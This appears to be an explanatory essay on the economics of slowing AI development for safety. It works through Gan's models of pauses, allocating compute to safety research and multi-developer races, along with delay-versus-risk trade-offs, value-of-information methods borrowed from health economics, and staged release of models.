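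When OpenAI resumed training, its most capable models no longer had internet access. OpenAI has also used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that search its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had an outside connection.

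OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. A competitive cost is different from a cost to society. If a customer switches to an equally good rival, OpenAI loses the revenue but society loses very little. The cost to society is the work the idle systems would have done and the delay in whatever they would have produced. Nobody has published an estimate of that cost, or of how much the pause reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

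### Gan's model

Gan provides a way to calculate how much computing power and time safety measures would take in a hypothetical future. His model runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a period of 18 months at full speed. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, with 50% going to research on stronger models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research.

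Research raises capability, F, from 0 to 1. It speeds up as computing power grows and as the models themselves become better researchers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes all later models less dangerous. At any moment, the rate at which a catastrophe might occur is

monthly rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of operating a model of that capability, and it adds up for as long as the model exists. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Its total depends on how far capability advances, so slowing down spreads it over more months without reducing it. During a pause, only the first danger continues.

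Slowing down helps only if safety knowledge grows quickly enough to make up for the extra time spent near dangerous models. Gan assumes that safety research at its usual 5% share of the chips adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3% of all later risk. A year of research at this rate cuts later risk by about 64%. More computing power speeds up learning, but with steeply diminishing returns. Giving safety research all the chips, 20 times its usual share, makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

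Catastrophe here means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. To calculate its probability, Gan adds up the monthly rates to get a total, H, and then takes 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

### A guarantee at the lowest plausible productivity

Suppose a regulator must promise both a risk limit and a deadline before it knows how productive safety research is. Under the risk limit, the monthly rate of catastrophe will never exceed 0.049 for the three leading developers together, or about 1.6% each. Under the deadline, no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, since a foreign rival could catch up in about that time.

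Just operating the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a catastrophe rate of 2.82 per month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the rate about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip working on safety, so reaching the limit takes at least about 17 months.

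The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra 12. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take at least 34 months and no rule can satisfy both promises. The halvings fit into 30 months only if productivity is at least 57% (17.2/30) of the assumed value.

Even that is too optimistic, because a developer that used every chip for safety would never build the final model. Gan's solution is for the developer to use all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follow its original research schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety research. The developer can keep both promises under this rule if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The minimum is above 0.57 mainly because advancing to the final model is as dangerous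 as operating it, which adds one more halving.

| Productivity, compared with the assumed value | Shortest time to make the final model safe enough | Can the regulator promise both? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.6 | 29 months | Unknown |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes, at a cost of 13% of five years of AI services |
| 1 | 17 months | Yes, at a cost of 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, learning first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% figure assumes the higher productivity. At 0.69, full speed would be even more dangerous, so learning first would reduce the risk by more than 67 percentage points.

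The 13% is the share of the value of AI services that customers lose over five years. They receive no service for the first 30 months, then the same service they would have had at full speed. The loss is only 13% because most of the five-year value comes in the later months, when models are better and chips more plentiful. A government might find 30 months without service hard to defend to people whose work depends on AI, even if it believed the five-year figure.

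If the regulator can rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed, a much less demanding rule is enough. The developer does only safety research for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but about half of the value in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%. The more demanding rule would lower it to 2% at this productivity, because it allows for less productive research.

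Both versions depend on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it stops applying as models become more capable, the learn-first approach must be more productive than assumed to deliver both promised results.

### When a pause helps

The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. If the developer resumes at its old pace afterwards, Gan's model gives the value of a short pause, per month, as

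knowledge gained × risk still ahead − risk of operating the current model

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so one more month removes about 8% of the total remaining risk. If safety research keeps its usual share, the value turns negative just before month 16, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less risk left for new knowledge to reduce. A 12-month pause at the start, with research chips moved to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

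Some of the AI Futures Project's options would do harm if safety research achieved nothing. Gan's version of the minimum shares, which delays the final model by a year, would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models would be around for longer. A rule that made developers use older models for research would raise it by 16.8 points because most of the delay would come near the end.

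An early pause would still lower it by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. The reduction depends on fast advances being no more dangerous than slow ones of the same size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause could backfire.

### Who should give up the chips

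A regulator could also limit customers' losses instead of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, limits these losses to 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. He then looks for the use of computing power that lowers the risk most.

Extra chips for safety can come from serving customers or from research on stronger models. Only taking them from research delays development. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when the research is finished.

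The choice therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. If customers could use them all, their share would rise from 45% to 95% once the final model was complete, and they would lose a lot if that were delayed. If the chips were unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share would stay at 45%. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take chips from customers if the customers' eventual share will be above 63.5%, and from research if it will be lower.

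The answer also depends on the share of computing power that research already uses. Above about 64%, slowing research causes so little delay that it becomes the cheaper source of computing power, even if customers could use every chip it freed. At least 73% of one leading developer's computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If most of that is research on stronger models, the baseline answer is wrong for that company.

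With the 11.5% limit, taking chips from customers early in the 18 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Early is better because the safety research then protects more of what follows, and because chips are worth less to customers before the models improve. If the original probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Customers give up the same services in both cases, but the maximum acceptable cost is more than twice as high in the first because the probability falls by 24 percentage points instead of 11.

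### One developer or all of them

Both calculations assume that the developer follows the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that choose their own speed. Each gains commercially by finishing first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A single rule for all three, chosen to best serve their joint interests, would extend development to 69 months and cut that probability to 4.1%.

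Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the probability only to 53.6%. If one developer slowed down alone, its competitors would slow down by less, and the benefit would be much smaller than under a common rule. This supports OpenAI's complaint that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

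The calculation behind the 69-month delay counts only what the developers stand to gain or lose. Because it leaves out their customers and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm, 69 months is not the best delay for society.

### Judgments, not measurements

Gan took his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. These include the 18 months, the 75% probability, the one year a rival would need to catch up, and the drop in that probability to about 40% if outside assessors limited each company's risk. The group offered the figures only as an example and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe.

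The assumed value for the productivity of safety research comes from the same example. Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to cause it. The value therefore restates a guess about risk in different units and is not evidence that safety research works that well.

Gan also notes that other estimates of the risk are much lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when he reduces the starting probability to 25%, 10% or 5%, because he also lowers the risk limit in proportion. If a regulator instead kept the limit at 0.049 and the starting probability were 5%, the final model's unprotected rate would be only about twice the limit, and at the assumed productivity safety research could make up the difference in just over three months. The regulator could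 then promise both with far weaker research than Gan's thresholds imply.

The most useful result is the structure of the argument, which holds for any inputs. Meeting a strict risk limit requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and a deadline restricts the time available to acquire it. Nobody can guarantee meeting both the risk limit and the deadline without some minimum on how productive the research will be.

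### The cost of delay in growth

Gan reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately, but converting one into the other is easy if losing control of AI would kill everyone. Suppose five years of AI services are worth $10 trillion to Americans. Losing 13% of that costs $1.3 trillion. At $10 million per life, a fall of 0.04 percentage points in each American's risk of death would justify that loss. A fall from 75% to 8% is more than 1,000 times as large. But the value of AI services to customers may leave out much of the harm from a delay, including slower growth and later cures.

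Jones examined the trade-off with growth in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year, and people can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue as long as

growth rate > annual risk × v

where v is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. It starts at 6, so the right-hand side is 6% and people should go ahead. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

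If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, people should stop after 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. If the value of an extra dollar instead falls with the square of consumption, people should stop after 4.5 years, when the cumulative risk is about 4%.

Jones's condition also implies a maximum acceptable delay, although the calculation is not his. Postponing growth of 10% a year lowers consumption at every later date by about 10% for each year of delay. For a small reduction in risk, the longest delay worth accepting is therefore

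years of delay = reduction in extinction risk × v / growth rate

At today's consumption, removing 1 percentage point of risk justifies a delay of up to 0.01 × 6 / 0.10 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. The limit is longer for people who will be much richer anyway. At ten times today's consumption, it is ten months under the first assumption about utility and seven years under the second.

### The cost of delay in lives

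About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in up to 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so if every death counts equally, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, 0.075 points would be enough.

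Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point of view of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult. If only life expectancy counts, building superintelligence would be better for them than never building it, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%.

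That comparison makes delay look worse than it is, because people can delay AI to make it safer and still build it later. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Gan similarly finds that a later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge becomes outdated.

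Bostrom's two life expectancies can also be turned into a maximum delay. Suppose that waiting would lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. Without a delay, people can expect 0.98 × 1,400 = 1,372 more years of life. If a share x of them survives the delay, and people die at the constant rate that gives an average of 40 years, they can expect

40 × (1 − x) + x × 0.99 × 1,400

The two are equal when x is 0.9896, which takes about five months. The same method gives different limits under other assumptions, shown here with those from Jones's condition:

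| What people give up by waiting | Longest delay worth accepting to remove 1 percentage point |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year, at today's consumption | 7 months |
| The same growth, at ten times today's consumption | 10 months to 7 years |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years, if 1 in 40 people die each year | 5 months |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years, at the current death rate of about 1 in 130 | 18 months |
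| A life expectancy of 80 years, if 1 in 40 people die each year | 10 months |

The current death rate suits a short delay better, because the world's population is still fairly young and far fewer than 1 in 40 people die each year. It becomes less suitable for a long delay, as people now alive grow older.

On these figures, Amodei's extra year or two is easy to justify if the risk is near 75% and safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If the risk is only 2% and the extra time would halve it, one year may be acceptable, but two would be too long under most of the table's assumptions. The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 would require a much larger reduction in risk. If it meant a ten-year delay and the risk without the delay were 25%, then under Jones's condition, with today's consumption and the first assumption about utility, waiting would have to lower the risk to about 12.5%.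 With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the delay would have to lower the risk to 20% at the current death rate, or to 4.5% if 1 in 40 people died each year.

These maximum delays are probably too short, because they are based on the assumption that a delay would postpone all of AI's benefits. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models in the meantime, and a slowdown might even give them more computing power.

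Counting future generations changes the limits far more. On Kent's assumptions, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Even a year's delay that led to 60 million deaths would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1.7 billion. Someone who accepts that figure would wait a very long time for a small gain in safety, but only if waiting made AI safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours building the ability to slow down but accepts that the trade-offs could weigh against using it. A slowdown that safety researchers could not put to good use would lead to deaths and lost growth, and in Gan's model it could also make a catastrophe more likely.

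## Paying to learn whether a measure works

Uncertainty about how much a measure lowers the probability of harm does not necessarily change the maximum worth paying for it. But it can be a reason to pay for evidence, because people who learn that a measure is useless can stop buying it. The expected gain from learning more before deciding is called the value of information.

Suppose that an AI system that sets drug doses saves many patients but will also kill 30 over the next four years. At $10 million per life, those deaths are a loss of $300 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million has a 40% chance of preventing them all, and otherwise does nothing. Adopting it gains $20 million on average (0.4 × 300 − 100), so hospitals that must choose now should adopt it. If they could find out first whether it works, they would buy it only in the 40% of cases where it does, and gain $80 million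 on average (0.4 × 200). The difference of $60 million is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. It is the most worth paying for an instant test that is never wrong. In general,

EVPI = average of the best net benefit in each case − net benefit of the option that is best on average

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* points out that information has value only if it changes the decision. Here, a perfect test would stop the hospitals from wasting $100 million in 60% of cases, which again comes to $60 million. The answer depends on what the safeguard costs:

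| Cost of the safeguard | Average gain from deciding now | Average gain after a perfect test | Most worth paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $110 million | $116 million | $6 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| $120 million | $0 | $72 million | $72 million |
| $200 million | $0 (reject) | $40 million | $40 million |
| $300 million | $0 (reject) | $0 | $0 |

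Evidence is worth most when the decision is close. A safeguard that costs $10 million is such a good bet that there is little point in testing it first, unless it might do harm. If the same safeguard cost $200 million, it wouldn't be worth buying on present evidence, but it could be worth paying for a test.

### Imperfect tests and waiting

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the safeguard works. Hospitals that follow it will buy a working safeguard with probability 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8) and a useless one with probability 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2). Their average gain is 0.32 × 200 − 0.12 × 100 = $52 million, so the test is worth up to $32 million. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the safeguard would still be worth buying after a bad result.

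Tests also take time, and deaths continue while they run. If a perfect test takes a year, a quarter of the deaths happen before the hospitals act, so a working safeguard prevents a loss of only $225 million. The expected gain from waiting for the result is 0.4 × (225 − 100) = $50 million, which makes the test worth up to $30 million instead of $60 million. The test that is right 80% of the time would be worth only $8 million if it also took a year. If the perfect test took two years, waiting for it would gain no more than adopting the safeguard at once.

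The hospitals may be able to act and learn together. If the safeguard costs $25 million a year instead of $100 million at the start, they can use it during the test and cancel it if it fails. With a perfect one-year test, the average gains before paying for the test are:

| What the hospitals do | $100 million paid at the start | $25 million paid each year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard and never test it | $20 million | $20 million |
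| Adopt it, test it, and stop paying if it fails | $20 million | $65 million |
| Wait for the test | $50 million | $60 million |

The hospitals should adopt the measure while testing it if they can stop paying once the test shows it doesn't work. If they have to spend the whole $100 million up front, the result can't save them any of that money, and they would do better to wait for it before adopting the measure.

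### Why statistical significance shouldn't decide

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should not use this test to decide whether to adopt a treatment. It should pick the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if the difference isn't significant, because rejecting a new treatment means continuing with the old one, which may well be worse. The service should decide separately whether to pay for more research, based on the value of the information it would provide.

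*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reanalyses a trial as if it had recruited fewer people. The smaller the trial, the more often it failed to find a statistically significant effect, but the conclusion that the treatment was worth adopting hardly changed. *Decision curve analysis* calculates that proving a significant net benefit for statistical models that predict patients' risks could take samples in the millions. Patients would meanwhile go without models that probably help them.

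*When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* shows that a decision-maker needs less certainty as the possible benefit grows relative to the possible harm. The break-even probability is again the cost divided by the loss avoided, which is 33% for the hospitals' safeguard. A safeguard with the same cost that could prevent a $10 billion loss would break even at 1%.

Claxton's argument is sound, but it relies on the expected benefit not being overestimated. A significance test gives some protection against funding measures that look good by luck. A funder who drops the test should instead correct the estimates for the optimizer's curse, which removes the exaggeration without rejecting every promising measure with weak evidence.

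### Acceptability curves

Health economists often present their uncertainty as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which plots the probability that a measure is worth its cost against the threshold. To draw one, an analyst simulates the costs and benefits thousands of times and calculates the share of simulations in which the measure is worth its cost at each threshold.

A measure can be worth adopting even if its probability of a net gain is only slightly above 50%. If a measure has a 55% chance of gaining $100 million and a 45% chance of losing $100 million, it gains $10 million on average. Without further evidence, the decision-maker should adopt it, but a perfect test beforehand would be worth up to $45 million. If the possible loss were $150 million, the measure would lose $12.5 million on average, even though the probability of a gain would still be 55%. The height of the curve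 is therefore not enough to decide whether to adopt a measure, because it leaves out the size of the possible gain and loss.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, give a real case where the better choice was probably the wrong one. EECP is a treatment for angina that squeezes patients' legs with inflatable cuffs. For everyone the NHS might treat over ten years, they estimated:

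| Threshold per QALY | Probability that EECP is worth its cost | Expected net benefit | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 42.8% | £28.1 million | £185.7 million |
| £30,000 | 70% | £490 million | £83.2 million |

At a threshold of £20,000, EECP was cost-effective on average, even though it probably wasn't cost-effective in reality, because its potential gains over standard care were often large and its potential losses were usually smaller. Further evidence was also worth far more than the treatment's expected net benefit, so approving EECP without studying it further would have been a poor policy.

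Acceptability curves don't always rise smoothly from 0% to 100%, and Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, warn that textbooks have encouraged the belief that they do. The hospitals' safeguard costs about $3.3 million per life saved if it works, so its curve is at zero below that threshold and at 40% for every threshold above it. On average, the safeguard saves 12 lives for $100 million, so it is worth buying at any threshold above $8.3 million per life. Somebody who insisted on at least a 50% probability that it is cost-effective would refuse it even at a threshold of $100 million per life.

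### When to wait and when to act early

Irreversibility can favour either adopting a measure now or waiting. It favours waiting when people can't recover the cost of a measure that may turn out to be useless. About 19% of the cost of EECP was for machines, which the NHS would have had to pay for even if it later stopped using them. Treatment was also expensive at the start, and the average patient's benefits took 14 years to make up for that expense. Patients with a chronic condition can often start treatment later, so Claxton and colleagues argue that a health service should sometimes hold back a treatment even when it expects the treatment to be worth its cost.

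The case for acting early is stronger when the harm is irreversible, especially if the measure is easy to undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't get them back if the model proves dangerous. If the developer keeps them private for another six months, users go without access for that time, but the developer can still publish later. The case for a security upgrade against theft is similar, because the upgrade is no use once somebody has stolen the weights. A large data centre built only for safety research is more like the EECP machines, unless its owner could use the chips for something else.

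Lashkari criticised Jones for modelling safety spending as a single choice, when in reality people learn about the danger as they adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, do include learning. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries can't go back to the old technology and suffer continuing damage. An industry should adopt the new technology when

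gain this year > probability of disaster this year × probability of being unable to go back × loss from being stuck

As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The least vulnerable industries should therefore adopt the technology first and the others later, at an increasing pace.

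In the model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. The faster-growing technology takes longer because its potential damage grows along with its abilities, although the first industries can adopt it sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18. When the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The model's planner is indifferent to risk, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early.

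Those 40 to 60 years are not a good guide to how long society should delay AI. The model's growth rates are modest, and it can't handle growth faster than its discount rate of 4% a year. It also assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from use, a society that waits will learn little. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and suggest that it might justify experiments in a few industries.

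*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. It recommends that the regulator cap how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In the paper's model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm or more about success, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, society would want it to slow down too. The cap therefore gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows.

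Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This outcome was partly luck, but it shows that a pause can deprive people of knowledge as well as products.

### Approval with conditions

Health services can pay for evidence about a treatment instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. *When Does NICE Recommend the Use of Health Technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways NICE has done this. Under "approval with research", patients get the treatment while researchers study it. Under "only in research", patients can get it only by joining a study.

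The choice depends partly on whether approval would make the research impossible. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) points out that once everyone can have a treatment, few patients will agree to a trial in which they might not get it, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for one. A health service may then have to withhold a treatment from today's patients so that research can benefit future ones. A lower price can change the decision, because it raises the benefit of immediate approval and usually reduces the value of further evidence. But if a treatment might be harmful, even a price of zero may not justify approving it.

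Conditions work only if somebody enforces them. In 2011 Claxton and colleagues reported that NICE had no credible way to enforce them, since withdrawing a treatment from patients just because a company hadn't done its research seemed unethical. NICE's managed access agreements partly solve this problem. The NHS pays for a promising medicine for a limited period, normally up to five years, while the company collects data. NICE then appraises the medicine again, and funding for new patients ends unless NICE recommends it, so nobody has to make a separate decision to withdraw it.

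### Counterparts for AI

Staged release is the closest counterpart to "only in research". A developer gives a model to a small group, looks for problems, and then expands access. If 1% of users complete 3 million tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. The remaining 99% would complete about 300 million tasks in the same time, so up to 300 serious failures would still be possible. Staged release works best for accidents that many users would encounter and is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because the most dangerous people may not be in the first group or may wait until everyone has access.

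Developers can also stage a release by subject. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, in which industries with little potential for harm can adopt the technology freely while others wait until a set date. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with broad biology classifiers.

To test whether a narrower classifier is safe enough, a developer could use it on a random tenth of accounts and promise in advance to restore the old one if dangerous answers exceed 5 per million requests. Without such a rule, a developer that checks the results every day can stop on a lucky day and call the classifier safe. A trial that is going well should also have a rule for when to end. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* gives a rule for medical trials, which is to continue as long as the expected value of more data exceeds the cost of collecting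 it plus the benefits that patients lose by waiting.

Legislators could make a safety rule expire unless they renew it. If the hospitals' safeguard were a legal requirement that cost $25 million a year, a one-year rule with a perfect test would gain $65 million on average, compared with $20 million for a permanent one. But the extra gain depends on legislators following the evidence. If they always renewed the rule, it would gain only $20 million, and if they always let it lapse, only $5 million.

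Expiry dates also make it harder for companies to plan, and uncertain rules can discourage innovation. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. An expiry date makes most sense for a rule whose effects people can measure before it expires, such as a requirement to test models for a particular weakness. It makes much less sense for a rule against a rare catastrophe, because after a few years without a catastrophe, legislators would be tempted to drop the rule whether or not it had worked.

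### Catastrophes that happen only once

People learn very little about rare events by waiting. Suppose a government thinks a measure is equally likely to have halved the annual risk of an AI catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%, or to have had no effect. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise its confidence that the measure works from 50% to about 51%. It would need about 580 such years to become 95% confident. Even if the measure did work, the chance of going that long without a catastrophe would be only about 5%.

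Useful evidence therefore has to come from earlier steps, such as how often a monitor misses sabotage or whether developers adopt a new safety technique. This evidence can be valuable even though it can't show whether a catastrophe would have happened. For example, the $10 billion research programme has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a much better technique. If researchers would know after the first $2 billion whether it would succeed, a funder could stop when it was going to fail, saving $8 billion in nine cases out of ten, or $7.2 billion on average.

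The funder would still have to guess how much a successful technique would reduce the risk, because a value-of-information calculation starts from probabilities for how well the measure might work. The probabilities for EECP came from clinical evidence and from experts who had treated similar patients, but those for a measure against an AI catastrophe would come from people who have never seen such a catastrophe. A funder who was overconfident in these guesses would conclude that there was little left to learn.
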